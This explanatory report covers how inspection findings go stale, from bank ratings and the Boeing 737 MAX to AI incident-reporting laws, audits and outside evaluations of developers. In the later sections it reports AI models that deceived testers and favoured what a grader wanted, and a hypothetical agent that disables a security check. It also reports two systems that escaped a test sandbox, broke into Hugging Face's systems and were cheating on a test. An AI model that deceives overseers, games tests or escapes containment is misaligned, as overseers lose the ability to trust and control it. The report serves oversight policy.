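Random visits find fewer faults than targeted ones. If half of the targeted visits find a serious fault and 15 percent of the random ones do, moving 40 visits from targeted to random sites means finding about 14 fewer serious faults that year. A regulator might reasonably make fewer random visits once its model has passed several such tests, but it would need more again whenever the industry changed so much that the old data no longer predicted faults well.

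## How quickly an inspection result goes out of date

An inspector's conclusion applies to the equipment, software and staff in place during the visit. If the company later replaces a pump or rewrites a program, the conclusion may no longer hold, and nobody will know until someone checks again.

Most changes to a system don't affect a given inspection result. A change is "voiding" if inspectors would have to look again before relying on the old result. The system may still be safe after such a change, but the regulator no longer has evidence that it is.

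### A simple model

Suppose voiding changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a day. The chance that none has arrived t days after an inspection is e^(−λt). If inspections come every T days, the average of this chance over the whole interval is the share of time for which the latest result is still valid:

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a change that voids the inspection result happens every 60 days on average, λ is 1/60 per day. With yearly inspection, λT is about 6.1 and the result is valid 16 percent of the time, or about two months of the year. Monthly inspection raises this to 79 percent of the time.

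| Average time between voiding changes | Inspection every 365 days | Every 90 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 year | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| 60 days | 16% | 52% | 79% |
| 7 days | 2% | 8% | 23% |

To have a valid result 90 percent of the time, a regulator has to inspect between four and five times as often as changes that void the result occur. For a system with one such change every 60 days, the regulator has to inspect every 13 days.

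In the model, an inspection takes no time, but some take months, as at the Italian banks. Suppose inspectors examine a system on the first day and publish their result 90 days later. If changes that void the result happen every 60 days on average, the result has a 22 percent chance of still being valid when they publish it. The figure for yearly inspection then falls from 16 percent to about 4 percent.

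Changes may also come in clusters. If a company makes the same number of changes that void an inspection result but releases them in batches of three, the result of a yearly inspection is valid 43 percent of the time, because only the first change in a batch can void it. But if a company holds its changes until the inspectors have left, its results would be valid much less often than the model predicts.

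The model also does not account for gradual drift, in which many small changes add up although none would have worried an inspector on its own. With drift, the inspection result does not stop being valid on any particular day.

### How long bank examinations stay useful

The 60-day figure is invented, and a regulator would struggle to measure the real one for refineries or reactors. Better data exist for banks. American examiners visit thousands of banks and give each an overall CAMEL rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (critically weak). Every bank also files financial data each quarter. In the late 1980s, enough banks failed for researchers to check whether the ratings or the filings gave better warning.

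In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, Cole and Gunther (1995) tested how well the ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 predicted which banks would fail between April 1988 and March 1990, when 244 did. They compared the ratings with a statistical model that predicted failure from seven figures in each bank's latest financial report, such as its capital and overdue loans. For each method, they counted the failures among the 10 percent of banks it ranked weakest.

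| Ratings included | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by financial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Latest two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Latest three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Latest four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only those from 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings did slightly better than the financial data, but ratings more than about six months old did worse. Cole and Gunther's later journal article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), reports that ratings start to deteriorate noticeably in the second or third quarter after examiners assign them.

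The comparison puts old ratings at a slight disadvantage. Examiners generally visited banks rated 4 or 5 twice a year, so most banks with old ratings had looked healthy when last examined, and their ratings probably varied less. Ratings are also meant to describe a bank's general condition, not to forecast failure.

Some of the financial model's success came from recent examinations. When examiners find that a bank has not admitted its losses, they make it correct its accounts, and the correction then appears in the financial data. The results therefore do not show that regulators could do without examinations, and Cole and Gunther concluded that such models should complement them.

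Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, tested how long a bank's previous rating adds useful information to its current financial data. Using about 49,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995, they tried to predict each new rating from financial data alone and from financial data plus the previous rating. For 1990, among banks whose previous rating was up to six quarters old, financial data alone predicted about 67 percent of new ratings correctly, and adding the previous rating raised this to about 75 percent. When the previous rating was older, both methods got about 40 percent right.

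Over the whole period, the old rating stopped helping after six to twelve quarters (one and a half to three years), but for banks that had been rated 3 or worse, this took only three to six quarters. It also went out of date faster in the early 1990s, when many banks were in trouble. Hirtle and Lopez describe six to twelve quarters as an upper limit on the time between examinations, since the old rating is useless by then, and they judge the legal requirement of yearly examinations to be reasonable.

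These results are compatible with Cole and Gunther's. After nine months, a rating is a worse guide than current figures, but it still adds some information to them. However, part of the effect Hirtle and Lopez found may come from the examiners, who presumably knew the previous rating and may have been reluctant to depart from it.

The simple model also fits the bank results imperfectly. In the model, a result loses value fastest just after the inspection, but the weight of the old rating in Hirtle and Lopez's forecasts stayed fairly steady for six quarters and then dropped sharply.

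### The Boeing 737 MAX

A bank's condition usually worsens over several quarters, but engineers can change software in one meeting. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, a new version of an old airliner, a year before the FAA approved the plane. The change was to MCAS, a program that could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots.

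In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. According to the *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report*, written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, about three hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

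Boeing never sent the FAA documents detailing the change, according to an inspector general's report summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and those responsible for approving pilot training said they did not. Boeing told the House committee that it had shared the expanded design with the FAA many times and that FAA staff had seen it working in test flights. Both accounts can be true, because the flight-test staff could know of the change without the engineers knowing.

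Boeing's safety documents also fell behind the design. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the expanded role of MCAS. The FAA received formal risk assessments of MCAS only in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld MAX Data* (2020), FAA managers told the inspector general that this timing was not unusual.

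By then the FAA had delegated most of the approval work to Boeing, whose employees checked compliance on the agency's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans. In 2015 the agency had decided to retain approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, which covered MCAS. But in December 2016, a month after Boeing submitted a new version, the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing. In early 2017 the FAA found that another safety analysis covering MCAS needed corrections, rejected it, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane in March.

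Boeing's engineers had seen some of the danger. In 2015 the company recorded that an unwanted MCAS activation could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. It repeated this in six updates up to 2018 but never told the FAA. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause MCAS to act wrongly. The plane still went into service with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time.

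Faulty readings from that sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. FAA engineers first examined MCAS in detail more than two months after the Lion Air crash.

The review team thought closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The late change to MCAS was only part of the problem, because FAA engineers had not studied the original version closely either. Boeing had presented it as a small addition to an existing system. The decision about the manual is the clearest example of an outdated result, because it was based on a description of MCAS that was no longer correct.

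The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process therefore allowed an important change without a proper review.

### Making companies assess their changes

The usual remedy is a management-of-change rule, which requires a company to assess each change before it takes effect and update the documents that depend on it. The company bears most of the cost, and its engineers are usually the first to know about a change.

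The aviation version is the Changed Product Rule. When a manufacturer modifies an approved design, it must assess the changed parts and anything they affect, but it need not reassess the rest. This saves a lot of work on a plane whose basic design dates from the 1960s. The review team found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems interact. It recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft, which would help with drift but make small changes more expensive. The inspector general told the FAA to update the rule, and the government's oversight website still lists that recommendation as open.

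A rule of this kind also depends on someone recognizing that a change matters and recording it. That did not happen with several changes to the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer or with Boeing's door plug. These cases come from accident investigations, which can show how the rules failed but not how many bad changes they stopped.

### Approval before a change

A regulator can instead forbid important changes until it has approved them. Its last review then stays valid as long as the company asks for approval every time.

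HSToday reports that when the FAA recertified the MAX after the crashes, it kept the decisions on whether the design changes complied with the rules instead of delegating them. The American fleet was grounded from March 2019 to November 2020. Those 20 months included Boeing's work redesigning the software as well as the review, but such a delay would be too long for routine changes, and waiting can be dangerous when the change is a safety fix.

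Prior approval gives companies a reason to describe important changes as minor. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. One of them wrote in an email that if they called it a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved the plan. A regulator that relies on prior approval therefore needs a way to find changes that the company has played down.

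### Inspection after a warning

Event-triggered inspection costs less, because officials come only when something has happened. When a bank's financial data get worse, supervisors examine it earlier than planned or examine one part of it. Cole and Gunther's results suggest that this works well for banks, since most of the failures were in a small group that could be identified from the data.

The trigger for a new inspection has to reach someone who can act on it. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS software pushed the same plane's nose down on another flight. A third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the stabilizer had moved or that the crew had used switches to stop it. The next crew did not learn the most important part of this near miss.

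A review triggered by an accident can be very thorough. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how a panel of experts reviewed the MCAS redesign, made Boeing submit its final fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine), and asked for the root cause of an error in one of them. The same demands in 2016 might well have exposed MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

### Permanent staff and continuous data

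Inspectors who work at a site every day, like the NRC's resident inspectors, can hear about a change while the company is still planning it. But they need enough time and expertise to study it. The FAA's dedicated Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. It had two technical staff for each of the company's aircraft programs. The review team thought some of these engineers might be recent recruits.

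Continuous data go out of date least, and the bank results are the best evidence for them. They also stay useful as the industry changes. Gaul, Jones and Uysal (2019), in *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings*, tested forecasts of poor ratings from 1984 to 2015 and found that the standard kind of model was still adequate and that newer methods improved on it only modestly.

Cole and Gunther noted that examiners are more likely to notice a new kind of problem, which may not appear in a bank's accounts until late. Models like theirs also need 50 to 100 failures to learn from, and aviation and nuclear regulators have far fewer accidents to use.

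### Comparing the schedules

The table uses the model to compare some of these remedies. It assumes that a change that voids the inspection result occurs every 60 days on average, and that each check covers the whole system.

| When the check takes place | Checks a year | Share of time the result is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Every 365 days | 1 | 16% |
| Every 30 days | 12 | 79% |
| Ten days after each voiding change, if the company reports them all | 5 | 86% |
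| Ten days after each voiding change, if the company reports half | 3 | 46% |
| Before each voiding change, if the company reports them all | 6 | 100% |
| Before each voiding change, if the company reports half | 3 | 50% |

Checks triggered by a change at the company do better than monthly ones with less than half the visits, but only if the company reports its changes. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on the company's candor. Continuous data do not fit in the table because they track a few measurements closely and leave everything else unchecked.

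Bank regulators combine inspection with self-reporting. They have quarterly data on every bank and bring examinations forward when the data look bad, but they examine most banks at least once a year regardless. Congress imposed the yearly minimum in 1991, after agencies had saved staff in the early and mid-1980s by doing full examinations less often, especially at small banks and those that seemed sound. The federal deposit insurer later concluded that staff cuts had made supervisors less able to detect problems in time. Cole and Gunther also cite a 1993 study by Alton Gilbert that found that failing banks cost the insurance fund less, relative to their size, if examiners had visited in their last year. The visits may have limited the losses, but banks that decline slowly are also more likely to receive a visit before they fail.

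### Findings that last

Some inspection results, such as those about a company's habits, should stay valid through many changes to its equipment. A company that tests its generators carelessly will probably test new ones carelessly too. If these habits change enough to invalidate a result only once every five years on average, the latest result from a yearly inspection will still be valid 91 percent of the time, even if the equipment changes every month.

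Hirtle and Lopez's results give this argument some support. An examination covers a bank's internal controls and risk management as well as its loans. The old ratings remained useful for a year and a half or more after newer financial data had become available, as one would expect if the judgments about management remained useful. But Hirtle and Lopez used only the overall rating, so they could not show which part of it remained useful. Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, also found that examiners' ratings help to explain which banks fail.

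Boeing still had trouble recording removed parts after many revisions of its instructions. The FAA's Boeing office had also found that employees who approved designs on the agency's behalf were under undue pressure. The review team recommended that the FAA review its corrective actions at Boeing since 2009 for recurring themes. Most of the equipment in those findings may have changed, but a pattern in them could still show where the company tends to go wrong.

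A company's habits can also change quickly, for example when it gets new owners or falls behind schedule. Ratings go out of date faster at weak banks, which suggests that a regulator should be most cautious about old findings where the last inspection went badly, because the company may have got better or worse since then.

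## What AI developers report and what outsiders have found

Frontier AI developers change their models often, so inspection findings about them would probably go out of date quickly. Regulators have few findings so far, because California's reporting law took effect only in January 2026 and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over the most advanced models in August. Most of what the public knows about failures inside these companies comes from the companies themselves or from outsiders they invited in.

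### What might count as a precursor

Nuclear analysts can score precursors because they agree on the accident they fear, which is damage to the reactor core. The closest equivalent for AI is the definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve an AI model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

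Some candidates for precursors to an incident like this are:

- A filter that should block help with biological weapons lets a dangerous answer through, but the person asking is a tester.
- A company trains a model for weeks without the monitoring that should catch misbehavior.
- During internal deployment, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks of many steps) disables a security check to finish its work.
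- A company skips a test that its own safety framework requires. The framework is the document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it will use.

The unmonitored training run is the closest to a dead backup generator, because the lack of monitoring matters only if the model misbehaves. The skipped test is more like a late generator test, which breaks a rule but doesn't necessarily weaken the safeguards.

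Specialists disagree on which of these events to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event with consequences such as injury, disruption or loss of property, which excludes near misses.

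There is also no accepted method for scoring these events. Suppose monitoring fails for 30 days, and analysts apply the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formula for broken equipment, which multiplies the added yearly risk by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. An analyst who thinks the lack of monitoring adds one in 10,000 to the yearly risk would get a score of about 8×10⁻⁶. One who thinks it adds one in 100 would get 8×10⁻⁴, a hundred times as high. Nuclear analysts disagree too, but they have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail.

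The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from their models. They may express the result as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix, as a probability distribution or in another suitable format. This flexibility is sensible while the methods are immature, but a regulator could not use the results to rank two companies' failures.

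### What three American states require

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. California encourages developers to report incidents involving other models but does not require it. If engineers learn to get the same ability from less computing, a very capable model could be exempt from mandatory reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called such thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommended ways to adapt them over time. Starting in January 2027, a state department must review California's definitions every year.

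A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy);
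- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception by the model is the only incident reportable before anyone gets hurt. It qualifies only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company's staff decide whether those conditions apply. Theft of model weights would not be reportable under this definition if it caused no death or injury.

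The report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Unlike an American nuclear event report, it does not have to include the cause of the failure or how it was discovered, so California's officials will have trouble learning which of a company's checks work.

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of an incident but set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that this office may pass reports to other government bodies. The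 office may also consider additional reporting requirements, so New York might be able to start collecting reports of near misses without a new law.

Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. It requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by waiting to finish an internal inquiry.

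All three states also require large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to submit summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are normally due every three months. In California a developer may specify a different "reasonable schedule", while in New York the state's office has to agree to one. These summaries may be officials' best chance of learning about misbehavior during internal deployment, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary.

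Employees can also report problems. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, which might include a serious near miss. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What the European Union requires

The European code covers more kinds of harm and sets deadlines according to severity. Once a developer that has signed the code learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days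 of resolving the incident.

The final report resembles a nuclear event report much more than California's short statement does. It must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events, and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. The code also commits companies to keeping relevant records before anything serious happens, because the information may otherwise be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they need it.

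The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, and some may be grounds for reviewing the safety framework. But companies report a near miss to officials only as background to a serious incident that seems connected to it. Officials would therefore learn about the warning signs only after the harm that an earlier report might have prevented.

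The table applies the rules to some events in which nobody has been hurt. The wording leaves room for argument in some cases.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A filter fails and a tester gets dangerous instructions | No incident report | The company considers it in its own risk assessment |
| A training run goes unmonitored | No incident report | No separate report |
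| Thieves copy a model's weights | No incident report | Report within five days |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring during ordinary internal use | Report if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Report if it leads to a listed harm, such as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A company skips a test that its framework requires | No incident report, but the state can fine a large developer | The company notes it in its own review of the framework |

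Regulators would not receive event reports about most plausible precursors. Some would be hard to define in law. Developers test filters by trying to break them, so failures are routine, and a rule requiring a report of each one would probably produce far more reports than these small offices could read. Training runs without monitoring are much rarer and easier to define, so a regulator could ask for reports of those without being overwhelmed.

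### Whether officials can check

The governor of California requested a report from Bommasani and colleagues, and the legislature cites it in SB 53. Drawing on the history of consumer products and energy, they recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers use the industry's expertise but independently verify its safety claims. The legislation California has enacted relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. A large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it could apparently comply by disclosing that none were involved.

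| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Explicit power to demand company records | No | No | No, but auditors can see them | Yes |
| Explicit power to test models | No | No | No | Yes |
| Explicit power to enter premises | No | No | No | None in the article on evaluations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit in the code |
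| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The state entries describe only the AI laws. An attorney general may be able to get documents in other ways, such as by suing a developer for breaking the law, but somebody has to suspect a violation first. Officials who receive only summaries and short statements will not often have reason to suspect one.

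European officials can do more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a set of escalating powers. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can first demand documents, and it can fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can then evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

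This power to inspect is real, but it mainly covers models. An evaluator who sends questions to a model can learn what the model does, but not whether the company reads its own monitoring alerts. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that it excludes a model used only internally. The code commits its signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, but signing it is voluntary.

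The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers in reserve if those are not sufficient. Developers may well be more candid in a dialogue than in an investigation. As with reports from nuclear plants or airlines, though, the reserve powers have to be credible, and the Commission has had them only since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists orders to correct problems among these powers, and the Commission adds that it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

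### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Under an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ in detail from the final law, a large developer must hire an auditor each year. This requirement starts in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

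The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it sends the redacted copy to the state. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois can also let developers meet its requirements by following designated federal rules, if those rules are at least substantially equivalent, including on audits.

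The false reports in Gujarat by auditors paid by the plants they audited suggest a weakness in this design. The Illinois bill partly guards against it by prohibiting either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibiting fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. There will be only a few large developers to audit, so losing one client could matter a great deal to an audit firm. The bill does not provide for anyone to repeat a random share of the auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

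In the engrossed text, the audit is also limited to the section on safety frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor might confirm that a company has a process for identifying incidents without checking whether it reported all of them. How deeply an auditor should look is also undecided, and a proposed scale called AI Assurance Levels is meant to help settle it.

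### Whether a developer would report

Kaplow and Shavell's model gives a rough idea of the incentives. Suppose a large developer in California breaks its own safety framework, and this leads to a reportable incident. If it reports the incident, the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking the framework. If it stays silent and is found out, the state can add up to another $1 million for not reporting. At those maximums, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. In New York or Illinois, where a subsequent violation can cost $3 million, that threshold would fall to 25 percent if failing to report counted as a subsequent violation.

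The attorney general could be more lenient with a company that came forward, since the fine depends on the severity of the violation. But none of the three laws promises leniency, whereas American aviation protects people who report their mistakes. Signatories to the European code recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little but does not waive any penalties.

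The state fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The European maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million. Developers probably worry more about their reputations and lawsuits than about the state fines. The states have reduced the worry about reputation by exempting incident reports from public records laws, so a company can report an incident without immediate publicity.

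### What the public can see so far

Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot yet tell how many developers have filed. The first annual summaries, which will contain anonymous, aggregated information, are due in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. The European Commission says its AI Office has received information from developers since 2025, but does not say how many incident reports that includes.

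A report of no incidents from California would be even harder to interpret than a low count of nuclear precursors, because the definition of an incident is so narrow. A high number would at least show that the reporting channel works, but the summary will not name companies, so readers will not know whether most of the incidents came from one developer.

The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The figure may be slightly too low because some governments may have arrangements they do not publicize.

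### What outside evaluators have found

The best evidence of what developers miss comes from outsiders who have examined their systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, including unmonitored training runs. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

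A gap in monitoring is a latent condition, and no state's definition of an incident would have required a developer to report one. Testing the finished model probably would not have revealed the gap either, because the fault was in the company's practices. This is good evidence that evaluators need access to a developer's internal systems as well as its models.

Outsiders have also found problems in models before release. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against using that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's *System Card* (2025) and said it had fixed a bug in that version. The tests put the model in rather extreme situations, so they don't show how often it would have deceived people in ordinary use.

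In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a more recent study by Apollo and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. A model trained this way may do well in a safety test without being any safer, much as Volkswagen's cars did well in the laboratory. The result comes from an experimental setup, but it gives auditors a reason to examine how a model behaves in ordinary work. The researchers could see the trend only because they had versions from several stages of training, which the public never gets.

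Government institutes do similar testing by agreement with the companies. OpenAI describes two examples in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that misled the agent could have taken over its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In both cases safeguards failed without known harm, and the governments learned of the failures because their own staff did the testing.

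These cases show that outsiders can find faults that a developer with many skilled engineers has missed. They cannot show how often this happens, because there are only a few and none had a comparison group. Estimating the rate would also require a list of the faults found by the developer's own staff, who have probably found many that no outsider has heard about.

The companies also decided which evaluators got access and what they could examine. A developer that invites evaluators in may be more careful than one that doesn't, in which case the findings understate the problems at other developers. It may also offer the systems it is most confident about. Evaluators who want to be invited back have some reason to be tactful, which is a milder form of the problem in Gujarat. Several of the findings are public only because the developer published them, and it may have left worse ones unpublished.

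The European code partly addresses this. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the access does not extend to models they keep for internal use. A company can also avoid the requirement if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

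### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

American officials can get records from a developer without an AI-specific law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

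The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. This power has an important advantage over the state reporting laws because the company does not decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. Investigators can ask for internal records, like those that revealed the hidden hazards at Upper Big Branch, and compare them with what the company told the public.

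But the FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, which may have little to do with early signs of failure. A company could describe its safeguards accurately to customers and still have dangerous gaps in them. The subpoenas do not show that either company did anything wrong. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

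The investigation could also make developers more cautious about what they write down, because a later investigator may use an engineer's candid record of a near miss against the company. If the FTC treats such records mainly as evidence of wrongdoing, companies may keep fewer of them, leaving future inspectors with less information.

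## How to audit AI developers whose systems keep changing

The outsiders who examined OpenAI and Anthropic found faults in particular models and monitoring systems, which the companies then changed. Before relying on such a finding, a regulator has to know how quickly the model or system it describes is likely to change.

### What changes and how fast

New models arrive every few months. In late July 2026, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as newly released. By October, OpenAI was using a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as the reference point for its monitoring rules.

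A model can be dangerous before its release, because developers use it internally first. In July, news broke that Sol and a stronger, unreleased research system had escaped from a sealed test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two systems were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

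The software around a model can change much more often than the model. It includes standing instructions, filters, the tools an agent may use, and the rules that decide which model answers which user. OpenAI calls part of this the "harness" and notes that it can affect how a model uses tools or recovers from mistakes. A developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon without releasing a new model. There seems to be no public count of such changes.

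Testing methods also improve. If someone finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities, last month's reassuring result may be wrong even though the company has changed nothing.

Governance, security practices and safety culture usually change more slowly, but not always. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, an auditor who had interviewed staff a month earlier would have had good reason to interview them again.

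### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for auditing these companies. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to develop such audits. The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. An auditor might test the best-behaved of a developer's many models, or test a filter that the company later loosens. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Thieves may also be able to reach the model's weights through the training system, even if the public product is well guarded.

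Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related argument about the law, which it thinks should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost figures are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

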